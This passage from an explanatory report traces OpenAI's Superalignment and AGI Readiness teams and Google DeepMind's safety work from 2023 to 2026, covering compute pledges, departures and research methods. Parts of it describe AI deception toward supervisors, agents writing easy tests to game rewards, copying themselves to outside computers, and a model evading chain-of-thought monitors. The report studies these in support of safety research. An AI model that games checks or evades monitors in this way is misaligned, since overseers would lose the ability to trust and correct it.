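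Alexander's inference depends on OpenAI actually spending the compute. A company that was only posturing might well promise a fifth of its chips, particularly if it had not said when, but it would not give them up. In July 2023, the main evidence of sincerity was that OpenAI had chosen Sutskever to co-lead the team, since a chief scientist's time is in high demand.

Critics focused on the plan to use AI to align AI. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, argued that a human-level system could cause havoc before anyone got it to solve safety problems. "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence", he said in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says it is doubling down*. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in an opinion piece for The Information that OpenAI should pause instead.

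Mowshowitz thought that an automated alignment researcher would be just as able to make AI more capable, so he saw the plan's first step as building something dangerous. He also doubted that alignment would survive being passed from each system to its successor, and compared the process to the game of telephone, in which small errors accumulate.

Filan raised a similar objection with Leike, that a system clever enough to solve alignment would have to plan, be creative and understand how AI systems go wrong, and that this combination might already be dangerous. Leike replied that the system could do small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing any long-term goal. He said his team could also measure dangerous skills, such as lying coherently or copying itself to an outside computer, and compare them with the skills needed for useful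 research. He considered it an empirical question which skills would appear first.

Filan wondered how small tasks could add up to 99.9 percent of alignment research, since even choosing the next experiment requires some view of the overall goal. Leike answered that people could supply that goal as context and judge each proposal as it came, so the system would never have to be trained on the outcome of a four-year project. He accepted that this would produce a less capable researcher. A less capable chatbot would lose customers, but an internal research tool competes only with human staff, who are slow to hire. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about long-term goals, but it is less convincing on supervision, because people would have to judge a rapidly growing number of research proposals, some of which they might not understand.

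Leike also said he would treat aligning GPT-5, then a future model, as one sign of progress. Mowshowitz objected that the team might learn nothing about a superintelligence from succeeding with GPT-5, and that this was the reason for having a separate project.

Leike told Filan that he most wanted to avoid a situation in which a new model was probably safe, some experts still had doubts, and every week of delay cost a lot of money. His remedy was to become much better at measuring alignment. Another remedy is to give somebody the authority to stop the release. OpenAI's announcement promised Superalignment people and compute, but it didn't mention that authority or give the team any say over the company's products.

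### The weak-to-strong experiment

Mowshowitz had written that if he were following OpenAI's plan, he would first test whether a less capable system could align a more capable one. The team's first paper, released on 14 December 2023, reported a similar test. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superintelligence. Their models shared GPT-4's general design and training data but differed in size, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest.

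For each task, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Because the model was weak, many of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the strong ceiling.

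They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

*PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)*

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75 percent, and the ceiling is 90 percent. The large model has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the large model reached the ceiling despite the bad labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than the small model.

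It isn't obvious that the value should ever be above 0, since the large model is trained to reproduce its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers hoped that the large model could already do the task from its earlier training and would need the labels only to identify which task to do, as a chess grandmaster could work out what a beginner was trying to teach.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Gap recovered with the best methods |
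|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, converted to two-way choices about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles, in which the model predicts the best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along, especially for large students |
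| ChatGPT reward modelling, in which the model predicts which answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | About 30–40%, using one technique that would not be available in practice |

The large gain on the language tasks came from adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differed from the supervisor's label. The model then copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary for a general audience, put its performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although the supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. The extra term didn't help in every setting, and it made results slightly worse for smaller student models.

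The team tried a miniature version of its long-term plan on chess. A small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than having the smallest model train the largest directly, which is some evidence against the comparison with the game of telephone. But the same procedure gave only small improvements on language tasks in early trials, and none on reward modelling.

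Reward modelling was the task closest to how companies align chatbots, since RLHF trains a model on a reward model's scores. The method also worked worst on this task. The researchers improved the result by first training the large model on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. They got the rest of the gain by stopping training at the best moment, which they could identify only by using the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers when supervising a superintelligence. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

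The researchers described their methods as proofs of concept and gave two reasons why even the good results might be too optimistic. First, a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be much better at predicting what a human judge would say, mistakes included, and could learn to give that answer instead of the true one. In the experiment, by contrast, the largest students were less likely than smaller ones to copy the supervisor's errors. Second, the large models had probably seen people discussing similar questions during their original training. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in that text, so it might be harder to draw out. A small experiment with image-recognition models partly addressed the second concern, because the stronger model outperformed its teacher without having seen any image labels in its earlier training.

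The experiment also did not test deception. Leike had told Wiblin that the team's basic job was to tell a system that wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are watching. The large models in the experiment had flawed instructions, but nothing suggests that they were trying to mislead their supervisor. The results therefore bear much more on whether people could get useful work from a cooperative superintelligence than on whether they could recognise an uncooperative one.

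Other researchers took up the method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used proofs and experiments to trace the method's main limits to the quality of the weak model, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and to training the strong model too much on the weak model's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warned that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to the strong one, but did not test this.

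### The grants programme

OpenAI announced $10 million in grants on the same day as the paper, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. The subjects included weak-to-strong generalization, ways to help people supervise AI, and interpretability, with an AI lie detector as one possible goal. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline, 18 February 2024.

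The grants brought in people who would never have joined a team of 20 or 30 in San Francisco. They were also easier to verify than the compute pledge, because OpenAI had published a total, a range of award sizes and a deadline. OpenAI's own share of the money is less clear. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million, which would buy fewer than 170 GPUs at $30,000 each.

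## How Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended, 2024

OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and within days of both team leaders leaving. It closed AGI Readiness that October, when Brundage resigned. Both times, the company moved the remaining members to other teams instead of appointing a new head.

### From the board crisis to the closure of Superalignment

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever co-led Superalignment and sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. He had lost confidence in Altman and sent other directors about seventy pages of Slack messages to explain why. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described these memos in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the investigation at length. Sutskever had concluded that Altman's behaviour did not create "an environment conducive to the creation of a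 safe AGI".

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part. He and several of the directors who had voted with him left the board.

Sutskever remained an employee for another six months but never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to Superalignment's work and no role in directing it, contradicting some press reports that he was leading the team remotely. That left Leike to run the team and argue for its compute. Executives decided whether to grant requests for extra "flex" compute, and according to the same sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing to persuade them.

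The executives routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions. The team still published its weak-to-strong paper that December, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike also clashed with Altman over a proposed venture to make chips. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to raise five to seven trillion dollars for it, and many employees learned of the plan from the news. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike wrote to him, urging him not to suggest falsely that anyone had approved the venture. Leike's team had no power to approve or reject it, so he could only object to how Altman described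 the team's involvement.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike resigned the same week. He wrote on X on 17 May that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he ended by asking his former colleagues to change the company's culture.

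OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Superalignment was roughly the size Leike had planned when it closed, so it would have looked healthy to anyone tracking only its headcount.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach based on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", in which experience with each model would guide the next step. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing models in development.

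The two approaches address different problems, though the contrast is a little unfair to Superalignment, whose main paper consisted of experiments on existing models. A developer can test a model for dangerous behaviour as long as somebody can recognise that behaviour. Superalignment's task was to prepare for systems whose work people could no longer judge. Altman and Brockman did not say which team would take over that task, or what would happen to the 20 percent.

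### How much compute the team received

Leike gave no figures for the shortage. Four days after his posts, Kahn published accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

His sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five supported Leike's account that access got worse after the board crisis, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both could be right, since a shortage that existed in July could have become worse in November. If the shortage began with the crisis, the likely cause is that the team lost its most powerful advocate. If it began in July, OpenAI had failed to budget for its promise while its chief scientist was still co-leading the team.

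Farrow and Marantz's reporting supports the second explanation. They wrote that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They also traced the team to the spring of 2023, when Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and began arguing for an in-house team. Leike told them that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". His remark identifies a benefit OpenAI could get as soon as it made the promise, because researchers who worried about AI had a new reason to stay. It doesn't prove that Altman never meant to supply the chips.

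Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. (A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job.) The researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that earned money, but the company disputes this.

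How far 1 to 2 percent falls short of the pledge depends on how OpenAI meant to spread the compute over the four years:

| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | Portion of that share the team received, at 1 to 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20% | Between a twentieth and a tenth |
| 20 percent in total, spread evenly | 5% | Between a fifth and two fifths |
| 20 percent in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1–2% | All of it |

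Two years before the New Yorker's figure appeared, one of Kahn's sources had offered the last reading as an example of how vague the promise was. On that reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team. Murati's reported answer is the best evidence against it, because if she had planned to deliver most of the compute in 2026 and 2027, she could have answered Leike's complaint by telling him to wait.

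The comparison in the table is also rough because the percentages may refer to different totals. The pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of "the company's compute", which was growing. If the company's compute tripled every year, as in the earlier illustration, it would have been about 2.5 times as large by May 2024, and 2 percent of it would have equaled 5 percent of the July 2023 total. At 2 percent, the top of the range, the team could have been receiving roughly what the even spread required by the time it closed.

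Old hardware has the opposite effect on the estimate. A team's share of chips overstates what it can do if its chips are a generation behind, because Nvidia's H100 can do roughly three times as many calculations per second as the A100, the chip it replaced. Older chips may also rule out some experiments, since training the largest models requires many fast chips in one place.

The New Yorker put the potential value of the 20 percent of compute at more than a billion dollars. On that basis, even 1 or 2 percent would be worth more than $50 million or $100 million, probably far more than any university group working on alignment had. The shortage would have mattered most for experiments on OpenAI's largest models, which outsiders could not do.

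All the figures come from people on one side of the dispute. Some of Kahn's sources may also have spoken to the New Yorker, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Farrow and Marantz had time to be careful, though. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they spent a year on the New Yorker article and interviewed more than a hundred people. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the team's allocations, but has not. The evidence that Superalignment received far less than 20 percent is strong, but the evidence for exactly 1 or 2 percent is weaker because it rests on the estimates of four people, none of whom has published the supporting records.

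### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five US senators sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). They first asked, citing Kahn's article in a footnote, whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources "to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps the company was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research.

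The wording of the senators' question made it easy for OpenAI to avoid a direct answer. They asked about AI safety, but the company had promised compute for superintelligence alignment, a much narrower subject. They also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company continued to uphold the commitment. He wrote that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and not just to one team. Altman repeated the point on X the next day, in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced. The pledge now existed in three versions:

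| Version | Work covered | Total to which the 20 percent applies | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | AI safety across the company | Compute secured by July 2023 | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | Safety efforts across the company | "The computing resources", with no date | None given |

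Kwon had a point that the compute was not promised to the Superalignment team alone. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin that the compute was not necessarily for Superalignment. Critics who accused OpenAI of inventing this in 2024 overlooked both statements. But the announcement tied the compute to one problem, how to control systems much smarter than people, while the letter described it as being for safety in general.

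The change made the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and monitors how people use them. This work takes compute and is safety work by an ordinary definition. By Leike's estimate, more than a hundred people at OpenAI were already helping to align current models in 2023. Under the new wording, their compute could count towards the 20 percent, although OpenAI would have done much of the same work to sell ChatGPT. If Superalignment had received 2 percent, the company could in principle make up the other 18 percent by counting its product teams' compute, without giving alignment researchers any more.

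The new wording also made a broken promise harder to notice. Superalignment's members knew how much compute they had and could say when it fell short, but nobody on a single team could add up the whole company's safety compute, particularly without a rule for what counted. Kwon gave no such rule and no figure for the first year, and the four-year period in the original announcement would not end until July 2027.

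BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI would allocate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to safety-related research over multiple years. Most readers would take that to mean a fifth of all the computing resources OpenAI had, but Kwon's letter still referred to the much smaller amount secured a year earlier.

Altman has since been vague about what kind of safety work OpenAI will do. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine's reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction), an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confusion over a phrase is weak evidence about the company's research. Altman's term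 "safety-adjacent" is more informative, because the scope of a pledge covering every kind of safety effort depends on what the company counts as safety.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a separation agreement that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that this clause existed. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, they could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. These shares can be a large part of a person's wealth. Josh Achiam, an early employee, testified in 2026 that his were worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. OpenAI's shares were worth much less in 2024.

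The news site Vox revealed the terms the same week Superalignment closed. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that it was changing its paperwork, and that former employees who had signed could contact him to have their agreements fixed.

The five senators asked for these promises in writing. Kwon answered that OpenAI would not enforce the clauses, except where the company and the employee had each agreed not to criticise the other. The senators had also asked about tender offers, the occasional sales in which employees of a private company can cash in their shares. If the company excludes a critic from a tender offer, they may be unable to sell their shares for years. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, but did not answer the question about tender offers.

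Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, looked into whether the agreements had kept employees from reporting dangers to the government. In a letter to OpenAI, he asked for copies of the revised agreements and the number of requests the company had received since 2023 from employees who wished to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). His staff had already asked the company for records twice in July.

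The agreements limit what can be concluded from the record before May 2024. An employee who left quietly, or with a few kind words, might have had no complaint, or might have withheld criticism because a great deal of money was at stake. The agreements are also why so much of the early evidence on compute is anonymous. Several of the more detailed accounts by named people, including Leike's remarks to the New Yorker, came after OpenAI promised not to enforce the clause.

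### How many safety researchers left

Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had alleged an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, gave the best-known estimate of the losses. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained in August 2024. He said people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, and that nobody had organised the departures.

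Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. The weak-to-strong paper, from Superalignment's main project, had twelve authors, and at least five of them (Burns, Kirchner, Wu, Leike and Sutskever) had left within nine months of its publication.

Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Schulman's departure was particularly awkward for OpenAI, which had put him in charge of its alignment research after Leike resigned. He stayed in that role for less than three months.

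Kokotajlo's figures have several weaknesses. He had left OpenAI in April, so he must have learned of most of the departures from others. He was also a committed critic who had called the race to build AGI reckless. His starting total of 30 is hard to reconcile with the known teams, since Superalignment alone had about 25 members in May and other people worked on AGI Readiness and Preparedness. He probably counted people whose work he considered relevant, and another insider could have counted differently. If the starting total was 40, the same 14 departures would be 35 percent instead of nearly half.

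The definition makes an even larger difference. Kolter, the OpenAI director who chairs its safety panel, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, including the teams responsible for safeguards, preparedness, model policy and investigations. His figure is nearly two years later than Kokotajlo's and covers far more kinds of work, so the two are compatible. OpenAI could have lost half of its researchers on the long-term problem while adding many people who deal with the misuse of current products.

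Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready to handle it. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

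Not everyone from Superalignment left OpenAI or changed subject. Kokotajlo said that he had friends still working on AGI safety there, and that some former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Those members were absorbed into other teams, but the research programme as a whole had lost many of the people who designed it.

Some prominent researchers would not consider this much of a loss. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun have argued that AGI is decades away and that the fear of AI wiping out humanity is exaggerated. Goldman answered that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the most effective ways to control current models. RLHF, which began as safety research, is an example. This record makes it risky to dismiss the work as speculation, though it doesn't guarantee that the next such project would be useful.

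### AGI Readiness

Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that AGI Readiness would close. OpenAI did not publish the team's size. The team worked on policy and needed far less compute than Superalignment, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain its closure.

ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* lists Brundage's main subjects as the social effects of language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), regulation of the most advanced AI, and compute governance (using chip controls to influence who can build powerful systems). Pamela Mishkin led the team's economic researchers, who moved as a group under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

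In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when AGI arrives, and did not claim that OpenAI was off track. But news reports presented his departure as another blow to safety at OpenAI, and Futurism's *The world is also not ready* took its title from his post.

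He left mostly because he thought he could do more good elsewhere. He wanted to influence AI from outside the industry and to research topics he had no time for in his job. He also wanted more independence, because he found it hard to judge an organisation impartially while working there and thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from a company with money at stake. He felt he had finished much of what he came to do, having already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to fix.

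Brundage left partly because of OpenAI's limits on publishing. The company reviewed what its researchers published, and he wrote that the constraints had become too much for him, though he considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's own rules. Fortune reported that his main reason for leaving was that he wanted fewer constraints. His account is much milder than Kokotajlo's description of a "chilling effect", but both men describe research on certain subjects becoming harder to publish at OpenAI.

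Brundage had called the position his dream job, and nothing in his post suggests that OpenAI pushed him out. He said he wanted to work on AI from outside the companies, and he later became the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*. His personal reasons for leaving do not explain why OpenAI closed the team, because OpenAI could have replaced him but decided that it could do without a separate group for this work.

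Staff outside the safety teams also left that autumn. Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, another research vice president, had all announced in September that they were leaving. Two of the three had been involved in refusing requests for compute from Superalignment, which had closed four months earlier.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher on AGI Readiness, left a few weeks after Brundage. She wrote to her colleagues that she was glad OpenAI had supported "slightly weird" policy research, such as work on whether AI systems could have experiences. She could not see a place for herself to continue that research with the team gone.

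On 7 May 2026, she testified for Musk in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She told the jury that her team had studied the risks of AGI and ways to reduce them, and had been especially worried that a few companies might control most of the world's AI capability. She said that during her years at OpenAI, the company had shifted its focus from research towards commercial products. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

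According to the Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that OpenAI gave members of the disbanded teams the chance to find other jobs in the company. She looked but found none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She told the court that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

According to the newspaper, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would close. Superalignment had already closed in May, so either Campbell or the reporter conflated the two closures. The error doesn't affect what she said about her own team, but her testimony is a poor source for the dates.

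In cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as the compute OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. A central part of OpenAI's defence was that it needed commercial partners to pay for its mission. Campbell agreed that commercial AI products required the compute but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her claim is easier to defend for policy research than for alignment research. Leike's whole plan depended on using compute to solve alignment, and he complained that he had too little. A smaller, noncommercial OpenAI might have given safety researchers a larger share of its compute, but it might also have had far less compute overall.

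Kolter disagreed when he testified for the defence five days later, saying that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. He had joined the board in August 2024, three months after Superalignment closed, so his experience did not cover how the company had treated that team.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found for OpenAI and Altman because Musk had filed his claims too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The judge had barred the lawyers from turning the case into a trial of AI safety in general, and the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had neglected its safety teams.

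## Growth of safety work at Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, ran the combined laboratory, which builds Google's Gemini models. Its safety researchers now worked for the developer of a major product. Over the next three years, their work spread from one small team into many parts of Google.

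### Teams, councils and reporting lines

DeepMind's closest counterpart to OpenAI's Superalignment team is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which grew out of two older teams. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes it as the laboratory's main team for technical work on existential risk. At the time, it had two parts. AGI Alignment studied how to supervise advanced models and understand what happens inside them. Frontier Safety ran dangerous-capability evaluations and developed the company's safety framework.

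In February 2024, Google announced a wider AI Safety and Alignment organisation. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported that it combined existing teams and was hiring. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist who split her time between DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, led the organisation. She told TechCrunch that she wanted models "to know what they don't know" and to account for the variety of human values. By August, her organisation contained the AGI team, a Gemini Safety team that trained current models to behave safely, and a group working on differences in values and viewpoints.

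In 2024, Dragan led the AGI team with Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. By July 2026, Shah was leading the team.

Two internal councils review Google DeepMind's work. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations, according to the company's *Responsibility & Safety* page. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Senior employees lead both councils, so neither is independent of the company.

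Hassabis headed this structure until August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, would run it. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and oversees the development of Gemini and the Gemini app. The executive above the safety researchers is therefore responsible for the products they might want to delay, as Hassabis largely was before him.

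### People and compute

Shah and his coauthors reported that the AGI team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled in about twenty months (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). When a reader asked how large the team was, one author replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on how one defined the team. That range implies a team of about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

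The estimate covers AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, but not the Gemini Safety team, Google's responsibility teams or its central Trust and Safety staff. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 180,000 employees at the time, so the AGI team made up between one in 6,000 and one in 3,600 of them. Most Alphabet employees sold advertising, ran data centres or did other work unrelated to building AI models, so the ratio is a poor measure of the laboratory's priorities. The team was about the size of Superalignment or somewhat larger.

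The team's newer posts describe its work in detail but give no headcount. A count of the AGI team alone would now miss much of the growth in Google's work on severe risks from its most advanced models. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team did much of this work in 2024. Two years later, it involved "a huge number of teams across Google", including security engineers who also have other duties.

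Information about compute is scarcer still. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) tell applicants that the team has "substantial amounts of compute", but give neither a quantity nor a share of the laboratory's total. Outsiders cannot estimate the share because DeepMind's total is also uncertain. The wording is too vague for anyone to accuse Google of breaking a promise, as former OpenAI staff did over that company's 20 percent pledge.

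### From the 2025 plan to monitors inside Google

In April 2025, the team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper setting out its overall plan. It sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems. The paper concentrates on the first two. It proposes that developers defend against misalignment by first trying to train a model whose goals match their intentions, then monitoring and restricting the model in case the training has failed.

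In the accompanying post, Google DeepMind explains that a monitor must recognise when it cannot tell whether an action is safe, and should then block the action or refer it for further review. By July 2026, the AGI team and Google's security staff had built monitors into AI agents that the company uses internally. Shah and Farquhar wrote that they were still improving the monitors' quality and coverage.

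Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is one training method that supports the first line of defence. It addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning, which can teach an agent to take an early step that makes cheating possible later. For example, an agent rewarded for writing tests and then a program that passes them may learn to write easy tests so that a bad program will pass.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the rewards that follow from it, *r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …*. MONA credits that step only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, *r₁ + a₁*. The overseer approves steps that seem likely to be useful later, so the agent still has a reason to follow a long plan. But it gains nothing from the success of a trick that the overseer did not foresee and approve.

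MONA therefore removes the incentive for this kind of cheating even if nobody would have detected it. But the agent also has no incentive to pursue a good plan whose benefits the overseer cannot predict. Leike accepted the same tradeoff at OpenAI when he proposed judging an automated researcher's suggestions one at a time.

The team has also studied when people can trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer. In earlier experiments, this text often misrepresented how a model reached its answer, and many researchers concluded that it was useless for monitoring. Shah's team replied that most of these failures occurred on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model needs the written steps, so they should contain information useful to a monitor. The team's experiments supported this argument,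 as models struggled to evade monitors when a task required written reasoning.

Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, tested the argument on a much stronger model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The finding fits the team's theory but also shows a limit, because as models improve, more tasks become easy for them, including some that could do serious damage. Google says it avoids training models against its monitors, since a model trained that way could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour.

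The team has been open about other projects that went badly. In 2024, it focused much of its interpretability research on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns a person might recognise. It later tried these tools on practical problems, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort to other work.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers also tested debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge picks the winner. When only the debaters could see the relevant information, the judge did much worse than a judge who could see it directly. When everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The researchers thought the models argued well but judged poorly. They have continued to work on debate, and most of their newer experiments are unpublished.

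The largest change since 2024 is that the team now works on current Gemini models. It used to avoid them because such work took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future systems. Shah and Farquhar now think that present models resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress on them may carry over. They acknowledge in their hiring post that the earlier policy probably made them late to some useful projects. The results include probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, which Google has put into its products.

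This gives the researchers more influence over what Google releases. It also exposes them to the same commercial pressures that OpenAI's safety researchers faced with RLHF. The team says it will continue researching how to align much more powerful systems. The share of time it spends on that research, compared with work on Google's releases, would be a better sign of its independence than its size.

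### Who decides under the Frontier Safety Framework

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Google describes the framework as a set of protocols for severe risks from the most advanced models (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which cover less severe risks and carry lighter internal obligations.

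The AGI team and partner teams elsewhere in Google contribute to the evaluations, and outside organisations run some independent tests. Staff then combine the test results with other evidence. When it announced version 3, Google DeepMind (2025) said that each assessment includes identifying the risks, analysing what the model can do and explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable.

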